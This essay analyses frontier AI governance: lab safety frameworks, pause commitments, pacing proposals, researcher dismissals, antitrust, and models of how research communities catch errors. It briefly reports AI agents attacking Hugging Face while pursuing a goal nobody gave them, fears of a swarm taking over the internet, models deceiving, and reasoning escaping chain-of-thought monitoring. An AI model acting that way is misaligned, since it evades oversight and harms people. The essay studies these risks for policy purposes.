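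At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies each promised to decide in advance which risks they would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep the risks below that level. Each also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed. At the end of 2025, METR, a non-profit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI, counted twelve companies with such policies. All twelve had signed the commitments, though some did so only after the Seoul summit. That is a fair record for a promise with no penalty attached, but ten months after the deadline, eight signatories had still published nothing that METR counted.

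Four of the largest developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to exchange information about risks and safety methods. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. When the forum opened, it accepted only companies that develop and deploy frontier models, so a new laboratory that had released nothing would not have qualified.

A company can keep its promise to publish a policy and still have a weak one. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first to publish, and the Future of Life Institute gave both a D+ for existential safety in the summer of 2026. Altman conceded that September that the older policies had focused more on releasing finished models than on developing them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so a check before release would have come too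 late. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before any large round of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman hopes other laboratories will develop their own versions, though each would still be judging its own argument.

### Which new laboratories have signed up

Very few neolabs appear on any of these lists. The table compares four of the best-funded ones with Magic, a start-up that makes AI for programmers. The last column refers to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors that six large companies signed in September 2026.

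| Company | Year it started | Signed the Seoul commitments | Policy on METR's list, end of 2025 | Signed the White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 2022 | Yes, after the summit | Yes | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | No | No | No |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | No | No | No |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2026 | No | No | No |
| Discovery Loop | 2026 | No | No | No |

Timing explains part of this, since none of the last four companies existed publicly when the others met in Seoul, and two of them started after METR's count. A laboratory that hasn't signed may also still have safety rules. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left in November 2024. She then joined Thinking Machines and presumably took some of OpenAI's habits with her, but outsiders can't hold a company to rules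 it hasn't published.

Magic's example suggests that a start-up can write a safety policy before it has a dangerous model. It may find this easier than an established company does, because the policy doesn't yet stop it from doing anything.

State laws could fill the gap, but some exempt young companies. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish and follow a safety framework. Smaller developers still have to report serious incidents and publish some basic facts when they release a frontier model. Illinois also uses a $500 million threshold.

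Revenue is a poor measure of what a neolab can build. Safe Superintelligence has reportedly raised $8 billion, which is sixteen times the $500 million threshold but doesn't count as revenue. A company with that much money could train a very powerful model and use it only for internal research without having to publish a safety framework. Most of the neolabs in The Economist's count had no commercial product, so many of them could also be exempt if they get near the frontier.

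The exemption has a sensible purpose. Amodei has repeatedly argued that rules should spare smaller companies that are not working at the frontier, according to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. But his reason doesn't apply to a company with no sales and a model as good as Anthropic's. A threshold based on computing power or test results would better separate such a company from small ones with weak models. A computing threshold could still miss some neolabs, which hope to reach the frontier with much less computing power.

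### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what other developers were doing. In February 2026, the company replaced this commitment with a promise to delay a potentially catastrophic model only while it believes it has a significant lead.

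Anthropic had rewritten a smaller promise before. Its 2023 policy sorted models into safety levels and said that the company would define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, because its tests had suggested the model might help novices make biological weapons. By then it had published general thresholds for level 4, but not the detailed warning tests it had promised. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported this, and a spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic hadn't hidden the change, which appeared in a marked-up document on its website, but a rival that relied on the original wording would have needed to read every revision.

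The February 2026 change matters more for the effects of a split because it ties Anthropic's caution to its lead over rivals. Armstrong and colleagues predicted that the leader of a race would take only as much care as its lead allows, and Anthropic has written something close to that into its policy. If every frontier laboratory adopted the same clause and several were nearly level, none of them would have to delay. A group of researchers could create this situation by leaving the front-runner and helping another company catch up, even if everyone involved cared about safety.

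A company that keeps an unconditional promise may be overtaken by a careless one. But rivals can base their plans on such a promise, which is hard to do when the promise depends on Anthropic's private opinion of its own lead.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' problem to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that, for each company, hurrying while its rival slows down is worth 3, both slowing down is worth 2, both hurrying is worth 1, and slowing down alone is worth 0. Whatever its rival does, each company does better by hurrying, so both hurry and get 1 when they could have had 2. Inspections alone wouldn't help, because a company with proof that its rival had slowed down would still hurry.

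At least one leading laboratory claims to have different preferences. Lawfare quotes it as saying it expects it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. If that is true, hurrying alone must be worth less than 2 to this laboratory, perhaps because it fears a disaster or because its staff would revolt. Two such laboratories would be happy to slow down together, and would mainly lack proof that the other was doing so. However, a laboratory can safely say this while nobody can provide that proof.

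### The staff letter and Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wrote that companies and countries were under heavy pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

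Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* pointed out that the employees who signed the open letter were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown at the time. That made the letter easier to sign, particularly for executives. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, later put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier laboratory employees. A far larger share of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter that helped to bring Altman back, but that letter didn't ask for help in slowing the company down.

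Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how a group of models could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

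He also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone in a sustained way, so a company that paused would have had little to study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable answer to people who accuse him of changing his mind, but it also implies that the right time to slow down is when the models are already dangerous.

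His plan began with embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a company with much the same access as its employees and check that it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to that step on its own. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

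According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis expressed support for the plan, and Altman said OpenAI would let in independent evaluators too. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing". The refusals came from governments. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly.

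Supporting the plan committed the executives to very little, since only the first step required anything definite of them. ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* relayed a Washington Post report, published by early November, that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had gone on releasing advanced models. This is consistent with Amodei's proposal, because he had said that pacing would not mean an end to training or technical progress. But it makes the executives' support in September weak evidence of a shared norm, and delays are better evidence because they require a laboratory to give something up.

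### Two statements on 30 November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The company will extend the delay if safety work is not far enough along by January.

Anthropic used the pause to move engineers from making models more capable to safety and security. Dozens had already switched, and more than 100 others were on the way, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The engineers found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's own systems. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei acknowledged would recover some of the lost time.

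Amodei argued that a six-week delay is substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its closest rival by three months, the delay would use up half of that lead. But a delay of fixed length restrains a company less as its research speeds up. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a year with six weeks taken out would still contain about 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old rate.

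WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company's shares, which had begun trading eleven days before, rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay, and the essay contained plenty of other news. But pressure from investors should have made such a delay difficult, and it didn't prevent this one.

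Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei thinks 60 to 90 days would be right, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company's wait is therefore less than a quarter of what its own chief executive recommends for everyone. The gap roughly indicates how much more caution Anthropic might accept if it didn't have to act alone.

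In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI can improve AI. It would also bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. He thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

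A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal. They want to limit how far AI can surpass people, and to raise the limits as safeguards and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and called on other developers to make the same commitment, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

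OpenAI's request had some credibility because in September it had paused training and testing of its most capable models. It said the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it made such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and Brockman favour many successful companies over a single winner, with common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind.

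OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, for its thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the words that actually came next, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ) raised to the power −1/*n*. For example, if it gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, which is about the same uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely words.

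This has the advantage of being a single number that every language-model developer already works with. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes its serious problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who first proposed the idea, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published figures from internal code, so outsiders can't check them. A company like Silver's, which bets on learning by trial and error, could build something very powerful that predicts text badly.

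Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They would have laboratories agree on the standard, while Amodei would have it set by law. OpenAI's leaders have at other times wanted governments to do more. In an earlier post, Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

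If the field keeps splitting, Amodei's version has one clear advantage, because a law would also apply to companies founded later, while an agreement applies only to those who sign it. A law with a $500 million revenue threshold would lose much of that advantage, since it would exempt new companies until their revenue reached that level.

### People who carry rules between companies

Companies also influence one another informally. Amodei writes that when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Having more employers could strengthen this effect, because researchers with several good offers can be more selective.

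This is a chief executive's account of his own recruiting, and Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suggests that some candidates may simply be saying what a new employer wants to hear. His bigger objection is that Anthropic, by competing at the front, encourages others to hurry as well as to copy its safety practices. Amodei accepts that there is a tension. He thinks a leading company has more influence, but says that a company can also set an example from further back.

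The people responsible for safety also change jobs often, which can weaken a rule as easily as spread it. OpenAI set up a Preparedness team in 2023 to watch for catastrophic risks. It moved the team's first head to other work in July 2024, and his successor had left the role by April 2025. OpenAI then spread the work over several teams and put a committee with a rotating chair in charge of governance. That may be a good arrangement, but a rival lab that had come to trust the team's first head would have had to rebuild that trust twice.

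Some researchers have tried to establish a common rule. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can check this chain of thought for signs of deception. In an influential paper, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several organisations urged developers to preserve this means of checking. Doing so is getting harder, and Brockman has said that advanced models may do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

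Keeping models' reasoning readable is a good candidate for a shared norm, because a company that does so may lose to one that doesn't. It is also specific, and laboratories could agree on it before unreadable reasoning becomes standard, much as opponents of mirror life acted before anyone had built it. Balesni was doing "cross-company work" on this at OpenAI in 2026.

Evaluators who work with several companies are probably the most useful channel. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack, and in October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. An evaluator with access to both companies can tell whether one's safeguards are unusually weak, without either company revealing its secrets to the other. But METR and Redwood described their OpenAI investigation as brief, and they saw only what OpenAI let them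 see. If dozens of neolabs reached the frontier, a few small non-profits would struggle to inspect them all. These evaluators would also use the same methods everywhere, so a mistake in METR's tests could mislead every company at once.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had introduced the term "pacing". The researchers and the company disagree about the reasons for the dismissals.

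OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential company information with an outside safety organisation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI told NPR each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a public statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI's research leaders wrote of "a significant breach of trust" that the researchers had not mentioned, and denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

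Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in person that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added in the post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing any intellectual property, and the researchers' joint letter said he removed sensitive details from material before passing it on, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

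Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove that access.

METR declined to comment on the dismissals. Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't tell whether Korbak and Balesni gave METR something they shouldn't have. OpenAI may have good legal reasons to say little, and people who have just lost their jobs have reasons to present themselves well. Zvi reported that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, perhaps partly because of OpenAI's past. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the two researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says the alleged leak was a pretext for punishing him for taking security concerns to the board.

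Either way, the dismissals could make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator. If the researchers are right, staff risk their jobs by being candid. If OpenAI is right, three experienced people still misjudged or ignored the limits, and a nervous colleague may decide to say nothing. In their letter, the researchers asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Doing so would help in both cases and wouldn't require OpenAI to admit anything.

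The letter also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed and was finalising contracts with evaluators. Evaluators with employee-like access would depend less on one contact such as Korbak, because they could look at many records themselves. But they would still need employees to tell them which records to check.

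### A safety pact or a cartel

Companies that agree to delay their best products look much like a cartel, whose members agree to sell less so they can charge more. US antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of their benefits. Courts judge others by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A company that joins a coordinated pause can't be sure which approach a court would take.

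The suspicion has a sound basis in economics, because the same conditions make both safety pacts and price-fixing pacts easier to keep. A standard calculation illustrates this. Suppose *n* equal companies share a total profit of 1 a year as long as all of them respect an agreement, and each values next year's profit at a fraction *δ* of this year's. A company that breaks the agreement takes the whole profit for a year, after which the agreement collapses and competition reduces everyone's profit to zero.

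Keeping the agreement is worth 1/*n* this year, *δ*/*n* the next and so on, which adds up to 1/(*n*(1 − *δ*)). Breaking it is worth 1. The company keeps the agreement if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which requires *δ* to be at least 1 − 1/*n*. The minimum is 0.5 for two companies, 0.8 for five and about 0.92 for twelve, and a thirteenth company raises it by less than 0.01. With more companies, each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by breaking the agreement, so only very patient ones keep it.

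The same formula describes a promise to charge high prices and a promise to train slowly, except that fear of disaster gives companies another reason to keep the second promise. A regulator who sees two or three AI companies agree to slow down may therefore reasonably ask whether they are trying to keep prices high, prevent a disaster, or both.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern within laboratories that cooperating on safety could attract antitrust scrutiny. It quotes Anthropic's request that regulators issue guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. An article in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission say they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. It also discusses safe harbours, legal protections for companies that stay within stated limits.

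Amodei and Altman disagree about how much antitrust law hinders coordination. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman said that companies could begin without waiting for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. Both can be right because they were largely talking about different actions. A company can invite auditors in, or delay its own model and say so, without making an agreement with a competitor. Most of what Anthropic and OpenAI have done so far is of this kind. A joint promise to stop at the same perplexity score would be much closer to the kind of agreement that worries lawyers.

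Some critics suspect that the companies mainly want to keep newcomers out. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to a drug company writing approval rules so expensive to follow that nobody can sell a generic version. It objects especially to restrictions on open models and to government power to block models that fail a safety test. Anthropic would probably gain if rules kept out cheaper rivals. But Amodei's support for lighter rules on small companies doesn't fit the accusation very well, and a frontier laboratory that spends hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model can probably afford to have it tested.

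If lawmakers exempt young companies from safety rules, a well-funded one can reach the frontier without publishing a safety framework, which gives its rivals a reason to relax theirs. But if the rules cover every young company, some that pose no danger will spend their money on paperwork or never start. Rules that apply once a company starts training a model near the frontier would avoid most of both problems. They would also let the public agency enforcing them set any delay, so laboratories wouldn't need to negotiate one with each other.

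## Whether separate research agendas find errors sooner

A law that makes every laboratory pass the same safety test will do little good if the test is wrong. People who favor a split argue that researchers who leave to pursue their own ideas may notice a mistake that everyone at the old laboratory missed. Computer simulations of scientific communities support a limited version of this claim. In these simulations, groups do better on hard problems when their members try different things for a while and then learn from one another. Researchers can work this way inside a single company, and founding more companies doesn't guarantee that they will.

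### How scientists can abandon the better idea

In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist, Palmer, reported finding no bacteria living in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers and worked on reducing acid instead. But Palmer had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. In 1979 Robin Warren saw them with a different stain, and he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for discovering that they are the main cause of ulcers. The error could have persisted without anyone behaving badly, since it was reasonable to trust a large and careful study.

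In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a model devised by two economists to study how whole communities make this kind of mistake and who should see whose results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with doctors who must choose between an old drug and a new one.

The doctors know that the old drug works half the time. The new drug is slightly better, but they know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random level of confidence that the new drug is better. In every round, those who are more than 50 per cent confident prescribe it and the rest prescribe the old one. Each doctor then uses her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with to update her confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for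 revising a probability in light of evidence.

The old drug's success rate is already known, so doctors learn nothing by prescribing it. If they all go back to it, they get no more evidence about the new drug and the mistake becomes permanent.

Suppose the doctors know that the new drug works either 55 or 45 per cent of the time. Each success multiplies the odds that it is the better drug by 55/45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number. One doctor treats ten patients and only three recover. With four more failures than successes, the odds fall by a factor of about 2.2 (1.22⁴). If she was 60 per cent confident before, she is now 40 per cent confident and gives up on the drug. A result this bad or worse happens about one time in ten, even though the drug works 55 per cent of the time.

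Suppose there are five doctors, all between 55 and 68 per cent confident in the new drug. One gets an unlucky batch of results, and the other four each see five recoveries in ten, which is no evidence either way. If all five share their results, the unlucky batch lowers everybody's confidence below 50 per cent and nobody prescribes the new drug again. If they are arranged in a ring and each shares results only with two neighbours, the unlucky doctor and her neighbours give up, but the other two carry on, and their later results may persuade the others to try the drug again.

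Zollman's simulations showed the same pattern. Communities with fewer links took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better option.

### A narrow range of hard problems

Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the benefit usually disappears. Zollman's two options had almost identical success rates, 50 and 50.1 per cent. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage over full sharing fell below two percentage points when the better option worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent.

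Larger communities also have less to gain from limiting communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, groups that shared everything were right 99.12 per cent of the time, while rings were right 100 per cent of the time. But the rings needed 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the groups that shared everything. If a round took a week, the rings would take 38 years and the other groups less than five months.

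Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that fewer links between researchers help only when learning is difficult, because there are few researchers, little data, or options that are hard to tell apart. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of this field, Zollman (2025) similarly finds that a mixture of approaches helps with difficult problems and hardly matters for easy ones.

AI safety is plausibly one of the difficult problems, because few people work on it and two methods for controlling a very capable system might look equally good until one fails badly. But it may also have a deadline, whereas the models give a community as many rounds as it needs. If superintelligence is a few years away, finding the right answer in 38 years would be no more useful than settling on the wrong one.

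There are also better ways to stop a group from settling too early than hiding results from it. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that some researchers could keep testing an option that looks worse, or that everyone could insist on more data before dropping it. They also describe an earlier simulation, which Bruner co-wrote, in which some participants are biased and try only to win the rest over. Well-connected communities do better in that simulation, presumably because honest evidence from elsewhere dilutes the biased reports. The simulation is relevant to AI because the companies that publish safety results also sell the models.

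However, the simulations leave out the kind of mistake Palmer made. The simulated researchers are misled by bad luck, which averages out as more results arrive. Palmer's stain would probably have missed the bacteria in 10,000 patients too. More data from a faulty method can't correct the errors it causes, so somebody has to use a different method.

Safety research seems especially vulnerable to this second kind of error. In the experiment described earlier, human feedback made a system more convincing but no more accurate. A laboratory that measured only the judges' approval would have seen steady progress. Ten laboratories measuring the same thing would have seen it too, and their agreement would have made the result look more reliable.

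### When researchers stop trusting one another

After a split, researchers may still be able to read each other's work but be less willing to believe it. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) studied this in *Scientific Polarization* by changing Zollman's model. In their version, all scientists see each other's results, but the further apart two scientists' opinions are, the less each trusts the other's data.

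Jill, a hypothetical scientist, is 40 per cent confident in a new theory. Her confidence would rise to 60 per cent if she were sure an experiment had produced a certain result, and fall to 20 per cent if she were sure it hadn't. She thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. Another scientist, Ian, then reports that he got the result.

If Jill trusts Ian completely, she moves to 60 per cent. If she trusts him less, she weighs the possibility that his result is real against the possibility that it isn't. In one setting of the model, a gap of 25 percentage points between their opinions leaves her 75 per cent sure that the result is real, so her confidence becomes 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20, or 50 per cent. If the gap is 50 points, she is only 50 per cent sure that the result is real, as she was before he spoke, so her confidence stays at 40 per cent however many experiments Ian publishes.

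Small differences can grow into large ones in this way. O'Connor and Weatherall give the example of two scientists who start out 60 and 30 per cent confident in a new theory. The first tests it and gets a good result, which might move them to 88 and 45 per cent. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap has widened from 30 to 43 points, so the second scientist will discount the next result more heavily. If she is still below 50 per cent when the gap gets too wide, her confidence stays there, because she doesn't test the theory herself and ignores the people who do.

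Across all the settings that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half of the simulated communities became permanently divided, 40 per cent agreed on the better theory and 10 per cent agreed on the worse one. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on the settings and a community counts as divided even if only one scientist holds out. The comparison with the unmodified model, in which scientists trust all evidence equally, is more informative. Those scientists always end up agreeing, as *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) also reports. A milder form of distrust never divided a community permanently, but it made agreement take two or three times as long.

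O'Connor and Weatherall's real example is Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. Some doctors believe it can persist for years and treat it with long courses of antibiotics. Most doctors think the lasting symptoms have other causes, and they cite controlled trials in which long treatment didn't help. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies. But the skeptics regard the doctors who prescribe long treatment as quacks, and those doctors suspect the skeptics of serving insurance companies or industry.

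AI researchers have similar reasons to dismiss one another. Yann LeCun thinks Amodei exaggerates the dangers to get open models banned, so he might discount an alarming result from Anthropic whatever its quality. Someone at Anthropic who considers a rival reckless might discount reassuring results from that rival. Both reactions would be somewhat reasonable, because a company's interests affect what it publishes. Evaluators whom both sides trust would help, as would experiments that sceptics can repeat.

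How a split affects the search for errors therefore depends heavily on whether the researchers stay on good terms and keep publishing. If they do, the split resembles removing a few links from Zollman's network, which does little harm and occasionally some good. A hostile split is closer to O'Connor and Weatherall's model. If the new laboratories publish nothing, each has to learn from its own small set of results, which is how communities in the simulations most often go wrong.

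Founders are also likely to be stubborn, since many of them left their employer because they wouldn't accept its view. In these models, stubbornness and poor communication can both be useful because they keep an unpopular idea alive. But a community with a lot of both may never agree.

### Seeing what rivals do but not why

Laboratories can often see a competitor's decision without seeing the evidence behind it. Zollman's review explains the danger with a bag that contains either mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and announcing which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first three people all say red, and you go fourth and draw two blue marbles and one red.

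The first person must have drawn at least two reds. With your own marbles, that makes the count three to three or four to two in favour of red. The second announcement makes red a little more likely still, so you say red too. But the third person would have said red almost regardless of what they drew, and so will everyone after you. Twenty people can agree on the wrong colour because of the first one or two draws, even though each reasoned correctly.

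Experiments with people have largely confirmed that groups waste information in this way. Some participants ignore the others' guesses and announce what their own marbles suggest, which helps those who guess after them.

Something similar could happen with AI. If a careful laboratory releases a model after running a particular safety test, a second laboratory may take the release as a sign that the test is good enough, and a third may be reassured by the first two. An outsider would then count three laboratories as supporting the test, though only one had examined it. Publishing only the decision to release makes this problem worse, but publishing the results behind the decision would fix it, just as the marble game would be easy if everyone showed their marbles.

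### What happens in real research communities

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) is one of the best studies of what happens when a field loses a leading researcher. It examined 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61, and compared the small fields they had worked in with similar fields whose leading scientists had survived.

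After a star died, former collaborators published 20.7 per cent less in the field than the comparison would predict, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more. Within five years the newcomers had made up for the lost work. Many of them came from other fields, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be among the most cited. The newcomers worked on the field's main questions but drew on newer ideas and mostly didn't build on the star's work.

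Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their power over funding or journals to keep people out. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge them. But fewer newcomers arrived when the star's collaborators were close-knit or still controlled access to grants and journals.

This is good evidence that a dominant figure can narrow a field without meaning to, but weaker evidence that a split at an AI laboratory would widen one. Citations measure a study's influence rather than its accuracy, and Palmer's study was influential. A researcher who quits, unlike one who dies, may also dominate the new laboratory as thoroughly as the old one. Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying their results to fields organised very differently from the life sciences, such as particle physics, where expensive equipment means that a few huge teams do nearly all the work.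 Frontier AI looks more like particle physics in this respect. When Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, outsiders couldn't simply take over their research, because it depended on the company's models and computers.

Research on problem solving gives some support to keeping groups partly separate. *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, by Lazer and Friedman, simulates people who work on a complex problem and copy whoever is doing better. Groups that spread information quickly do well at first, but everyone soon copies the same decent solution and stops looking for a better one. Groups that spread it more slowly search more widely and eventually find better solutions.

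That is also only a simulation, but Zollman's review cites several experiments in which limiting what people could see of one another's work sometimes improved a group's results. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) ran another experiment, reported in *Facts and Figuring*, in which people worked on a complex problem in networks of 16. In some networks, most of a person's contacts were also in contact with each other. People in these tight clusters gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories to explain it.

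If that holds for AI laboratories, a single close-knit safety team might be good at discovering strange behaviour in a model but struggle to think of more than one explanation for it. Sharing the observations widely and having separate groups interpret them would remedy this. Splitting the research community could produce those groups but would probably also interrupt the sharing.

### Whether new AI laboratories look for different errors

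Many neolabs have a different idea of how to make AI more capable, but that doesn't give them a different way to make it safe. Anthropic, the most successful spin-off, trains the same kind of model as OpenAI and has a similar safety framework, and METR has examined both companies. Researchers who change jobs take their methods with them. This helps spread good tests, but it also makes the new employer less likely to notice those tests' flaws.

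A laboratory that builds a different kind of system may not provide an independent check on the existing ones either. David Silver's agents are supposed to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, so they might not write out their reasoning in words a person could check. His company would then need its own safety methods. Developing them might lead to useful discoveries, but it would also leave a small research community with two unsolved problems instead of one.

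The benefit of different methods also depends on publication. Suppose the leading models all share a hidden fault, and any one test has a 30 per cent chance of revealing it. If five laboratories use the same test, the chance that they find the fault is still 30 per cent. If they use five unrelated tests and publish the results, the chance rises to 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵). If they keep those results secret, at least one laboratory will probably find the fault, but each has only a 30 per cent chance of knowing about it.

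One large laboratory with five independent teams would also reach 83 per cent, but its managers might not pay for all five, particularly if four of the methods looked unpromising. Zollman describes this as a general problem with exploration, because the person who tries an unlikely idea bears the burden and everyone shares the benefit. Competing companies have the same problem, since a laboratory that spends a year on a safety method that fails has saved its rivals from trying it themselves. Governments and charities may therefore have to pay for some of the variety, whether or not the field splits.

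The new companies have a weak publishing record. Just over half of the neolabs that The Economist counted had released any code. Code is a crude measure, and a company with no powerful model may have no safety results to report. But investors are paying for ideas that competitors don't have, so founders have a reason to keep their methods secret. They could more easily publish the faults they find, because they can warn that a popular test doesn't work without revealing how to build anything.

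Researchers outside the frontier laboratories could supply much of this variety if they had enough access. Anyone can study an open-weight model's internals, retrain the model and repeat someone else's experiment on it. Outsiders can usually only prompt a closed model and observe its behavior, unless the company gives them more access, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

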